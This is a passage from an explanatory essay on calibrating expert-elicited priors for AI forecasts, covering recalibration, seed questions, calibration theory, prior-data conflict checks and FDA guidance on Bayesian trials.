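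There is also no good test of SHELF against Cooke's model. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the leading methods. The first study to score SHELF's agreed distributions had only three experts. O'Hagan adds that even the tests of Cooke's model measure how well experts predict the answers to other seed questions, not the quantities the study was meant to estimate.

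### Widening intervals after the fact

Cooke's model changes how much influence an expert has, but not the expert's intervals. In recalibration, the analyst checks how often the expert's past intervals missed the true value and widens the next one to match.

Suppose an expert's 90 percent intervals have contained the truth 70 percent of the time, and the true values are normally distributed around the expert's best estimates. A correct 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, while a 70 percent interval extends 1.036. Multiplying the width of the expert's intervals by 1.645/1.036, or about 1.59, therefore corrects them. For a time horizon, it makes sense to widen the interval on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10 to 30 hours into about 7 to 41 hours.

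If the misses are mostly on one side, the analyst can correct each percentile separately using the PIT values described earlier. For example, if 20 percent of past outcomes fell below the expert's 10th percentile, the analyst treats the expert's next 10th percentile as a 20th percentile.

Like conformal prediction, both versions assume that new errors will resemble past ones. An expert who has seen the misses may already have widened the next interval, and the analyst would then widen it again for the same reason. Both versions also need a long record. If 14 of 20 intervals contained the outcome, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, and the right multiplier anywhere from 1.06 to 2.7.

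### Elicited numbers in AI risk models

Much of the judgement in AI forecasting goes into a model's inputs. The AI Futures Project also adjusts its simulation's results by hand, and the size of that adjustment doesn't depend on anyone's score on seed questions.

Models of the harm that AI might cause depend even more on elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which researchers have applied to cyberattacks. Analysts break an attack into steps and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI with a given benchmark score would raise the chance of success at each step. They fit beta distributions to the answers and simulate the attack many times to get a range for the yearly damage.

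Good coverage for each input would not guarantee good coverage for the result. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and the experts are equally unsure about each one. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty about the whole attack is √5 (about 2.2) times the uncertainty about one step if the errors are independent, and five times if they are perfectly correlated. With perfectly correlated errors, a 90 percent interval that assumes independence would contain the truth only about 54 percent of the time, even if the experts were perfectly calibrated on every step.

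Finding the experts is difficult too. Participants at the workshop behind the paper thought useful estimates require people who know both the risk domain and AI, and that few people do. Some suggested skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute, but nobody knows whether they can judge something as technical as an AI's effect on one step of a cyberattack.

### Language models as simulated experts

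A cheaper option is to ask a language model to play the expert. Jackson and colleagues call some early results promising because simulated experts' risk estimates have correlated highly with people's. But estimates can correlate highly even when their intervals are far too narrow, and human experts disagree so much on these questions that matching them proves little. Using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is also circular.

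In the main test in *QuantSightBench*, 11 models gave 90 percent intervals for 1,000 quantities, with answers from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could first search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The hit rates given earlier come from this test and range from 61.5 percent for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Wording affected the models as well as people. When the prompt did not state a probability level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74 to 67 percent. In a separate test, three models gave wider intervals when the prompt asked for 95 percent intervals instead of 80 percent ones, but their coverage fell further below the stated level.

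These results probably overstate how well the models forecast. The answers to two of the paper's three sample questions were public before September 2025. One asks about the $300 billion a year in climate finance that countries agreed in November 2024, and the other about the 260 deaths from the Air India crash in June 2025. But newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so today's models may do better than those tested.

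A language model can answer a thousand test questions in a day, which makes recalibration attractive, but the right correction depends on the question. Most of the models had coverage above 80 percent when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65 percent when it was above 100,000. Applying the bell-curve rule on a logarithmic scale gives a multiplier below 1.3 for the small quantities and above 1.7 for the large ones. An analyst who recalibrated on a mixture of news questions could not tell which multiplier to use for an AI's effect on a cyberattack.

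### Seed questions for AI capability

The same difficulty applies to human experts, so the choice of seed questions is crucial. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their performance on them doesn't predict how they will do in their own field. They suggest drawing questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data. Hanea and colleagues add that seed questions should cover each sub-field and have the same format as the main questions.

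Colson and Cooke describe a useful model, a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the 2006 commercial fish catch before the official figures came out. For the main questions, they estimated the same quantities in 2025, and what those quantities would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species. The best expert's calibration score was 0.45, the worst was about one in a billion, and only two of the nine experts received any weight.

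The AI equivalent would be to ask experts for intervals on evaluation results that exist but are not yet public. METR, for example, could collect intervals for a new model's time horizon before publishing its estimate. Asking about scores on particular families of tasks would add more questions and test whether experts understand where AI is strong and weak.

Forecasts of public benchmarks are easier to organise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and look at what they believe about other topics, which is close to Cooke's idea. But a single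 benchmark can be a noisy test. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

The format of the seed questions is a bigger obstacle. The most important AI forecasts are about when something will happen, but most of the available seed questions are about what a score will be on a fixed date. Analysts could ask experts when the record ECI score will pass a certain level, but only the questions where this happens early would resolve in time to set the experts' weights.

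Cooke's calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. Ten questions about benchmarks in the same quarter, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, carry less information than three independent ones. If a strong model came out that quarter, an expert who always expects fast progress could get nearly all the weight for being right about a single event. Spreading the questions over several quarters would reduce this risk, as would including some that depend less on the latest model, such as the same survey's questions about the capacity of large data centres and the share of junior staff among technology companies' new hires.

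## Where the coverage requirement fails for elicited priors

Analysts can discard a statistical model whose intervals miss too often. But an elicited prior is meant to record what an expert believes, and an expert can have good reasons for a belief that lowers coverage. Critics can raise five objections to holding elicited priors to the coverage standard. Supporters of calibrated Bayes have a reply to each, though some replies are much better than others.

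### One event, several possible reference sets

Human-level AI can first arrive only once. An expert's 90 percent interval for the date will either contain it or miss it, so talking about coverage requires grouping this forecast with others. Suppose the expert's 90 percent intervals have contained 18 of 20 benchmark scores, but only three of six dates on which a new technology reached the market. The hit rate is 90 percent for benchmarks, 50 percent for dates and 81 percent combined. The definition of coverage doesn't determine which rate applies to human-level AI.

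Physicists have a similar problem. *What is the Usefulness of Frequentist Confidence Intervals?* (Giunti, 2000) points out that only a few experiments, sometimes one or two, measure any given quantity in high energy physics. A set of intervals that small is of little use, so physicists judge each one alone. In 1998 the KARMEN experiment, which looked for neutrinos changing from one type to another, expected about 2.9 background events and saw none. A method with guaranteed coverage turned this lucky result into an upper limit about four times stricter than the experiment's normal sensitivity. Many physicists concluded that KARMEN had almost ruled out a rival experiment's positive finding. A year later, KARMEN had seen as many events as expected from background, and the limit was back near the normal sensitivity. The method's coverage was correct throughout, but that did not help anyone who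 relied on the 1998 interval.

However, a track record can be built from events that are not identical. Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that no two days of weather are alike, yet we can take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain and count how many were wet. An expert's forecasts on different questions can form a record in the same way. This answers the objection for experts who forecast often, provided the reader thinks the new question resembles the old ones. People disagree about whether forecasting human-level AI resembles the questions experts have answered before.

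### Coverage at values the expert considers unlikely

In the doubling-time example, the expert's prior was centred on 7 months with a standard deviation of 1, and coverage fell to 41 percent when the true doubling time was 4 months. Requiring 95 percent coverage at every possible true value would rule out this prior and almost any other informative one. The expert can reply that a doubling time below 4 months has only about a 1 in 740 chance, so poor coverage there is acceptable in exchange for narrower intervals elsewhere.

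Calibrated Bayes can use a weaker requirement. Under Rubin's conditional calibration, coverage matters most at the true values that could plausibly have produced the observed data. If the estimate is 4 months with a standard error of 1 month, and evenly spaced possible true values are weighted by how probable each makes that estimate, the expert's 95 percent intervals have an average coverage of 44 percent. If the weights also include the expert's prior, the average is 85 percent.

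Both figures are below 95 percent, so after such an estimate even the expert should hesitate to use the original prior on fresh data. But the gap between the figures comes entirely from the weight given to true values near 7 months, which is what the expert and the critic disagreed about. Rubin's standard is fairer to informative priors than requiring coverage at every true value, but it can't settle that disagreement.

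### Corrected priors and honest ones

An analyst can widen an overconfident expert's prior until its coverage is right, but the widened prior no longer represents what the expert believes. Some corrections also make the probabilities inconsistent. Suppose events that a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance happen only 20 percent of the time, so the analyst changes every 25 percent to 20 percent. If the forecaster divides the possible dates of a milestone, including "never", into four ranges and gives each one 25 percent, the corrected probabilities add up to only 80 percent, even though one of the ranges must be right.

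Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that this happens with every correction of this kind. Let f(p) be the corrected value of a stated probability p. If n ranges are equally likely, their corrected probabilities must add up to one, so n × f(1/n) = 1 and f(1/n) = 1/n. Joining k of the ranges gives

f(k/n) = k × f(1/n) = k/n

The only consistent correction that depends on nothing but the stated number is therefore no correction at all.

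The result doesn't rule out widening an interval. When the middle half of an expert's distribution is too narrow, the expert has given a probability of 50 percent both to the values inside it and to the values outside it. Widening the interval lowers the probability of the values that were inside and raises the probability of those that were outside, so the correction depends on the event as well as its stated probability. This is why the percentile corrections in the previous section are consistent.

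Kadane and Fischhoff also warn that correcting an expert's forecasts can make them worse. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easier ones, so a correction learned from hard questions would push answers to easy ones in the wrong direction. Kadane and Fischhoff would rather improve the expert's judgement through prompt, unambiguous feedback. That works for forecasts of quarterly benchmark scores, but an expert forecasting the arrival of human-level AI may wait decades for feedback.

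The corrected distribution belongs to the analyst, so the objection about honesty applies only if the analyst presents it as the expert's opinion. An analyst can treat an expert's interval as evidence and correct it, much as a doctor adjusts for a thermometer that reads low. Experts can also sincerely become less certain when they see their own record. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration* (2006), goes further and argues that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs both coherence (beliefs that obey the laws of probability) and calibration.

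### When the prior supplies most of the answer

A poor prior does little harm once there is enough data, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but a forecaster who has to publish this year can't wait for more. Suppose the data give an estimate of the doubling time with a standard error of 3 months. The prior then gets 90 percent of the weight, and the 95 percent credible interval extends about 1.9 months either side of a centre that stays close to 7 months. Its coverage is 96 percent if the true doubling time is 5.5 months, 58 percent if it is 5, and 0.3 percent if it is 4.

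When data are weak, the prior dominates, and the final interval is nearly the same as the one the expert would have given unaided. The expert's record then matters more, because an analyst can judge the final interval by how well the expert's unaided intervals have done. But such a record rarely exists where it would help most, because if many similar cases had been resolved, the analyst could have used them as data and the prior would not have dominated.

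### Experts who have already seen the data

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior describes beliefs held before the data arrive. AI experts already know METR's published estimates, and in SHELF, experts receive a dossier of evidence before they give any numbers. An analyst who then combines their judgement with the same evidence counts that evidence twice.

Suppose an expert starts from the prior of 7 months, reads an estimate of 5 months with a standard error of 1, and correctly moves to 6 months with a standard deviation of 0.71. The analyst records the updated belief as the prior and applies the same estimate again. The 95 percent interval narrows from 4.6–7.4 months to 4.5–6.8 months. Averaged over the expert's original prior, intervals built this way contain the truth 87 percent of the time. If the expert had started with no opinion and relied on the estimate alone, coverage would be 83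 percent.

Updating an elicited prior on data the expert had already seen is an error in the analysis. A coverage check could help reveal it, so the error is a poor argument against checking. Analysts can avoid it by using only data that appear after the elicitation, or by treating the expert's answer as a posterior and not updating it. The first option is difficult with time horizons, because new estimates reuse old tasks and often the same models. Asking experts what they would have believed without the data is probably even less reliable, since they can't forget what they know.

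### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Another objection to the coverage requirement is theoretical. A coherent Bayesian already believes that they meet it. Dawid proved this for someone who forecasts a series of events and learns each outcome before forecasting the next.

Let Π be the forecaster's probability distribution over everything that could be observed. Choose a set of forecasts by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "every forecast made in winter". After k forecasts, let p_k be the share of chosen events that happened, and π_k the average probability that the forecaster gave them. The theorem is that, with Π-probability one,

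p_k − π_k → 0

if the number of chosen forecasts grows without limit. The reason is that the forecaster expects each outcome, on average, to equal its forecast probability, given everything known at the time. The differences therefore cancel out in the long run, according to Π. The event can also be "the next score falls inside my 90 percent interval", so coherent forecasters are certain that their intervals will have the right long-run coverage.

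Suppose that, over many years, 80 percent of outcomes are above a forecaster's medians. A coherent forecaster must still give the next outcome an even chance of being above its median, because Π already took account of every possible history. Correcting the medians in response to the record would be incoherent. Dawid found this hard to accept. Miscalibration is a real possibility, and by Cromwell's rule, rational people should not give a real possibility zero probability.

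Dawid's solution was to treat Π as tentatively as a statistical model. The forecaster picks test events beforehand, and should revise or replace Π if one occurs that Π made extremely improbable. Dawid compared this to Box's cycle of building and criticising models. He admitted that the process is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to produce better forecasts than a coherent one.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane found the theorem less troubling. Coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent but would soon be wrong. Kadane also thought nobody could state a full Π, since this would mean anticipating every future discovery and deciding in advance how to respond to it.

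### Why no forecaster is calibrated against everything

Dawid had wondered whether a coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that it could not. For any forecaster, the actual probability of rain could depend on the forecast probability x, so that it is x + ½ when x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is larger. It would then rain on 80 percent of days with a 30 percent forecast and on 20 percent of days with an 80 percent forecast. The forecast and actual probabilities never match, so forecasts at any level that keeps recurring are miscalibrated.

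Mark Schervish showed in the same year that such failures are numerous, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) states the result in terms of a weak standard called high-low calibration. A forecasting system meets this standard if its average forecast error approaches zero both on the days when it forecasts at least 50 percent and on the days when it forecasts less. Every forecasting system fails this standard for uncountably many possible sequences of outcomes. There are also uncountably many sequences for which every computable system fails.

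Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answered with a stronger result, based on a game in which two players take turns adding a run of days to a sequence. The second player can always spoil the forecaster's calibration by making it snow on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50 percent, for long enough. The second player can therefore always avoid the set of sequences for which a given forecaster is calibrated, and in topology a set that can always be avoided in this way counts as negligibly small.

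An outcome that is "typical" in Belot's sense can still have probability zero. A forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will be calibrated with probability one, by the law of large numbers, yet the sequences for which this happens are negligible in Belot's sense. The result shows that calibration always depends on an assumption about the world, but it gives no reason to think that AI progress behaves like an opponent who reads the forecasts.

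### Opposed lessons

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster who receives feedback always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, a forecaster who sees a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also seem independent.

AI surveys usually fall into the second category, because experts answer many questions about the same year at once. Suppose an expert thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives intervals that would contain 98 percent of outcomes if progress is slow and 82 percent if it is fast. Each interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome, but the expert knows that the hit rate over many questions will be close to either 98 or 82 percent, so a hit rate of 82 percent would not show that the expert had made a mistake. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected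 that the widespread findings of overconfidence were sound, but they doubted the value of training people to be calibrated.

Teddy Seidenfeld was more dismissive of calibration in *Calibration, Coherence and Scoring Rules* (1985). All coherent forecasters are sure they will be calibrated in the long run, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one to another. In the short run, a calibration score gives people an incentive to make forecasts they don't believe, as in the earlier example of missing one question in ten on purpose.

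Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, instead blamed the Bayesian account of rationality, arguing that it forbids reasonable modesty because it makes people certain of success at tasks where failure is typical. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, replied that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of infinitely many separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Gong and colleagues, in *Deceptive Credences*, argue that Elga's proposal allows something worse, which is that a person can become certain of a false hypothesis. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks most of the worry disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations.

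Huttegger's emphasis on finite data seems right for AI forecasting, since nobody will ever score an infinite series of forecasts. Belot also saw no special problem here for practical statisticians. Dawid's theorem means that forecasters' confidence in their own calibration is not evidence that they are calibrated. The results of Oakes and Schervish mean that nobody can guarantee calibration in advance, but none of these results is a reason to ignore a track record.

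### What analysts can still test

Dawid's argument even makes one such test easier. If forecasts do not overlap and the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, coherence implies that the forecaster regards the hits as independent. Suppose 16 of 20 quarterly scores come in above the medians. The forecaster's own distribution gave 16 or more a probability of 0.6 percent. The forecaster can't attribute this to a shared surprise, because each new forecast should have taken the earlier scores into account. If all 20 questions had been answered on the same day, a shared surprise could still explain the result.

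Analysts can also test the data model without judging the expert. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) recommends doing this first, because no prior can correct a poor model. For time horizons, this means checking whether the curve relating task length to success predicts held-out results, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

If the data model passes, the analyst can ask whether the data contradict the prior. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, define a conflict as a prior that puts most of its probability on parameter values that are not feasible in light of the data. Their method is a version of Box's predictive check. It uses a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains everything the data reveal about the parameter:

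p = P(m(T) ≤ m(t))

Here t is the observed value of the summary, m is its predictive density under the prior and the model, and T is a random value drawn from that density. A small p means the observed summary was surprising under the prior.

In the doubling-time example, the summary is the estimate itself. Before the data arrive, it has a mean of 7 months and a variance of 2, the sum of the prior's variance and the squared standard error. An estimate of 4 months is 3/√2, or 2.12, standard deviations below the mean. An estimate at least that far from the mean in either direction has a probability of about 0.034.

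Box's original check uses the density of the full data, which can confuse a bad prior with a bad model. *A limit result for the prior predictive* rejects it as a check on the prior for that reason. Suppose the estimate is the average of four measurements, each with a standard deviation of 2 months:

| Four measurements | p from the full data | p from their average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5, 3.5, 10.5 and 10.5 months (average 7) | 0.016 | 1 |
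| Average of 4 months, ordinary scatter | 0.11 | 0.034 |

In the first row, the measurements vary far more than the model predicts, but their average is exactly what the expert expected. In the second row, ordinary scatter in the measurements partly hides their conflict with the prior.

### What a conflict check cannot decide

A p of 0.034 doesn't prove that the expert was wrong. If the prior and the model are right, an estimate this surprising still occurs about once in 29 cases. The standard error might also be too small. If it were 2 months instead of 1, p would be 0.18. Doubling the standard deviation of the prior has the same effect, so we can't tell from the estimate alone which of the two was too small.

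The result also depends on the choice of scale, a weakness that *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) points out. Expressing the same estimate as doublings per year instead of months per doubling lowers p from 0.034 to 0.019. An analyst who chose the scale after seeing the data could move a borderline result to either side of a threshold.

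The check can reveal a problem, but it doesn't measure coverage, so an interval that passes can still be unreliable. If the true doubling time is 4 months, an estimate passes (p > 0.05) only when it is above about 4.2 months. But the 95 percent credible interval contains the truth only when the estimate is below about 3.8 months. Every interval that passes therefore misses the truth, because an estimate agrees with this prior only when it is too high.

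An expert who has already seen the data will usually pass the test. Someone who reads about the estimate of 4 months and moves their prior from 7 to 5.5 months would get a p-value of 0.22 when the analyst tests the new prior against the same estimate. Vague priors also pass easily. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that, in its model of counts in several categories, a uniform prior always gives a p-value of 1.

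After finding a conflict, the analyst still has to decide what to do. Evans and Moshonov note that enough data can overcome a conflict. An estimate of 4 months with a standard error of 0.25 would contradict the prior more strongly, with a p of 0.004, yet the prior would hardly matter because the posterior would centre on 4.2 months. With the original standard error of 1, the choice of prior has a large effect. The posterior centres on 5.5 months under the original prior, and on 4.6 months if the analyst doubles the prior's standard deviation. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* describes one approach, in which the analyst sets out a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data and moves along it until the conflict disappears. This prevents the analyst from choosing a prior to get a preferred answer, but an expert may believe only the first prior in the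 series.

### A benchmark score one year ahead

The objections matter little for a forecast of the record ECI score a year from now, because the outcome will be known soon, forecasters can build a track record, and the data largely determine the forecast. Suppose an expert believes that the score rises by 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 2. Epoch AI's scores since September 2024 give a rise of 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of about 0.7. The expert's prior gets 10 percent of the weight and lowers the one-year forecast by 0.4 points, much less than the usual scatter of individual models around the trend.

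It also doesn't matter whether the expert has seen Epoch AI's data. The interval is for a future score, so counting the data twice can only make it too narrow, and this will eventually be visible in the record. It is reasonable to expect 90 percent intervals of this kind to contain about 90 percent of outcomes. The main limitation is the small number of independent years.

### A threshold date five years out

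At 14.2 points a year, the ECI would gain 71 points in five years. The date on which it does so depends on whether the rate changes:

| Change in the annual rate, each year | Gain after one year | Time to gain 71 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 points | 15.2 points | 3.9 years |
| None | 14.2 points | 5 years |
| −1 point | 13.7 points | 6.5 years |
| −2 points | 13.2 points | never (growth stops after seven years, 50 points up) |

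After one year, these paths differ by at most two points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter. The data therefore provide little information about the change in the rate, so the date depends largely on the expert's prior for that change.

The coverage requirement applies only in part in this case. Analysts can score the one-year forecasts that the same model implies, and check each new year of data for conflict with the prior on the growth rate. They can't yet measure the coverage of the five-year intervals, because ten non-overlapping forecasts would take 50 years. Good one-year intervals are compatible with every row of the table. A critic of the interval for the date will therefore mostly have to argue about the reasons for expecting progress to speed up or slow down.

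### The arrival of human-level AI

All five objections apply to a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. There is no agreed reference set, few people would accept the same list of plausible truths, and the experts have already seen the available evidence. Part of the forecast may rest on a quantity that current data can't be used to estimate, such as the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. METR could measure the growth of time horizons perfectly and still not know that threshold.

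Each year without an arrival provides some evidence, but a forecast with a long tail is hard to contradict this way. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 90th percentile for the arrival of an automated coder was 2085, so he gave more than a 10 percent chance that none would have arrived by any earlier year. An early arrival, however, could quickly contradict a forecaster who had considered it nearly impossible.

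Even when the date is known, it will provide only one outcome for testing the forecaster's intervals. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a forecaster's 90 percent intervals have 90 percent coverage or only 60 percent. A hit multiplies the odds in favour of 90 percent by 1.5, while a miss divides them by four. A miss is therefore stronger evidence than a hit, but neither would settle the question.

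Analysts can test whether experts' answers are consistent with each other without waiting for outcomes. Kadane and Fischhoff observe that calibration studies rarely do this. The test exposes a problem in the AI Impacts survey, whose date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than its date for machines doing every task. That order is wrong because occupations consist of tasks. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But an analyst who wanted a prior from that survey would have to explain the gap before asking about coverage.

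## What a reporting standard should require

Medical regulators have had to decide how far to trust conclusions that rest partly on a prior. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug's clinical trials before it can be sold, and some companies analyse these trials with Bayesian methods. A prior that favours a product could help it win approval even if it doesn't work. The FDA has given two answers to this problem since 2010, and forecasters of AI capability could borrow from both.

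### When the FDA asks for error rates

In its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010), the FDA asks companies to report the type I error rate (the probability of approving an ineffective or unsafe device) and the type II error rate (the probability of rejecting a safe and effective one). It cites Rubin and Box for the idea that Bayesian methods should have good frequentist properties. To estimate the type I error rate, the company simulates many trials of a device that falls just short of deserving approval and counts how often the trial succeeds anyway.

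If applied strictly, this test can cancel the prior's entire effect. Suppose a company runs a trial that measures a drug's benefit with a standard error of 1, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability of any benefit is above 97.5 percent. With a flat prior, the estimate must exceed 1.96, and a trial of a useless drug succeeds 2.5 percent of the time. If the prior is instead a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 1.77 is enough, and a trial of a useless drug succeeds 3.8 percent of the time. To get back to 2.5 percent, the company would have to raise the required posterior probability to 98.2 percent. But the trial would then succeed only if the estimate exceeded 1.96, the same threshold as with the flat prior.

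The device guidance therefore allows a higher type I error rate when the FDA has confidence in the prior information. It also suggests ways to notice a prior that is too strong. The prior probability that the product works should be lower than the posterior probability required for success. Companies can also calculate an effective sample size,

ESS = n × V₁ / V₂

where n is the number of patients in the trial, V₁ is the posterior variance with an uninformative prior, and V₂ is the variance with the proposed prior. The difference ESS − n is the number of patients that the prior is worth. If it is larger than n, the prior may be too informative.

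The same calculation applies to the doubling-time example, in which the expert's prior has a mean of 7 months and a standard deviation of 1 month. If the estimate has a standard error of 1 month, V₁/V₂ is 2 and the prior contributes as much information as the data. If the standard error is 3 months, the ratio is 10 and the prior contributes nine times as much, so a reviewer following the guidance would ask for changes.

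### What it accepts for informative priors

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) keeps the type I error rate as a criterion for trials with uninformative priors and for those that use Bayesian methods mainly to run a complicated design. If a company and the FDA agree that an informative prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, they can instead treat the posterior probability as the probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98 percent, they decide whether a 2 percent chance that the drug does not work is low enough.

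For these trials, the company reports how the design performs on average over a prior, such as the share of successful trials in which the drug really works or the expected coverage of the credible intervals. The average coverage theorem makes the coverage check circular if the simulated true values come from the analysis prior. The draft avoids this by distinguishing the analysis prior from the design prior, which generates the true values in the simulation. Companies should try several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

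The FDA draft also advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior contributes. A prior built from successful trials assumes that the drug has some effect, so the draft calls it philosophically inconsistent to judge the prior by assuming no effect. The confident colleague's defence against being judged at 131 days is similar. An informative prior changes which error rates the company must control, but the draft still asks for simulations with no effect, to show what happens when the data contradict the prior.

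The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods is not final. The Federal Register (2026) invited comments until 13 March, and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still called it a draft on 5 June. Even a final version would only be a recommendation. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* described the draft as the agency's clearest endorsement so far of Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, found it discouraging that calibration to the type I error rate came first among the proposed approaches, and pointed to an example in which mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning led to a mess.

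Neither document gives much support to priors based on opinion alone. The device guidance calls them potentially problematic because approval could be delayed if advisory panel members disagree with the experts. The 2026 draft lists expert consensus as a possible source of information and suggests formal elicitation for deciding how much weight to give earlier data, but in its main examples the prior comes from previous trials. The company behind Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, combined data from its final trial with data from an earlier trial of the same product. Someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has no earlier trial to use, so the FDA's willingness to take some posterior probabilities at face value does not naturally extend to that forecast.

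### Reporting the analysis and reporting the record

John Kruschke's Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines, published in 2021, are a general checklist for scientific papers. Under the guidelines, researchers should explain the model, justify the prior, detail the computation, describe the posterior, state the criteria for any decisions, show how the results change under other priors, and make the analysis reproducible. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the prior. The guidelines do not call for a record of how often the researcher's earlier intervals were right. That omission makes sense for a laboratory that estimates something once and never learns the true value.

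Teams submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in a common format before the outcomes were known, and the Hub's researchers published each model's coverage alongside measures of its accuracy. Teams did not have to justify a prior, and many did not use one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing summaries of the case forecasts because too many reported case counts had fallen outside the forecast intervals.

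AI forecasts mix quantities that resolve within months with judgements that nobody can test for years, so forecasters need records like the Hub's for the first and Kruschke's checklist for the second. Neither alone would have been enough for the AI Futures Project, whose model produces both from the same inputs.

### Priors that give way to the data

Besides reporting that a prior is risky, a forecaster can choose a method that does less damage if the prior is wrong. The 2026 draft describes several ways to discount a prior. One of them, the power prior, raises the prior's density to a fixed power below one. For a normal prior, a power of one half doubles the variance. This discounting is static because the prior loses the same amount of influence whether or not the data agree with it.

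A robust mixture prior discounts more when the data disagree. The analyst combines the expert's prior with a vague one and gives each a weight. In the doubling-time example, the expert's normal distribution might get 80 percent of the weight, and a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 months the other 20 percent. Bayes' rule updates the weights as well as the distributions. If w is the vague component's initial weight, its new weight is

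w q_v / (w q_v + (1 − w) q_e)

where q_v and q_e are the predictive densities that the vague prior and the expert's prior gave to the estimate. For an estimate of 4 months with a standard error of 1, q_v is 0.0658 and q_e is 0.0297. The vague component's weight therefore rises from 20 to 36 percent. The 95 percent credible interval becomes 2.7 to 6.8 months, compared with 4.1 to 6.9 under the expert's prior alone. If the estimate is 7 months, as the expert predicted, the vague component's weight falls to 6 percent and the interval is only 3 percent wider than the expert's.

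The FDA draft says that each weight can be read as the probability that its source applies, and that choosing the weights is the main difficulty. If the vague component started with a weight of 50 percent instead of 20, its weight would rise to 69 percent after an estimate of 4 months. Making the vague component wider is not always safer. With a standard deviation of 50 months, it spreads its probability so thinly that it makes an estimate of 4 months less likely than the expert's prior does. Its weight would then fall from 20 to 6 percent, and the expert's prior would almost entirely determine the result. An analyst should therefore show the results for several weights and widths, and present the mixture as the analyst's own prior, since the expert never agreed to the vague component.

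### Intervals that keep their coverage whatever the truth

A mixture reduces the harm from a bad prior but does not guarantee coverage. John Pratt showed in 1963 how to use a prior and still have exact coverage at every true value. The construction starts from the expert's ordinary credible interval. With an estimate y and a standard error of 1 month, that interval contains a possible true value θ when

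|y − (2θ − 7)| < 2.772

Its coverage varies because the estimates scatter around θ, while the inequality is centred on 2θ − 7. The two are the same only at 7 months. Pratt's interval replaces the constant 2.772 with a limit c(θ), chosen separately for each possible true value so that

P(|y − (2θ − 7)| < c(θ)) = 0.95

when θ is the truth. This limit is 1.96 at 7 months, 2.65 at 6 or 8 months, and 4.65 at 4 or 10 months. The interval consists of every θ that satisfies the inequality for the estimate actually observed. Since the true value satisfies it in 95 percent of repetitions, coverage is exactly 95 percent, whether or not the prior is any good.

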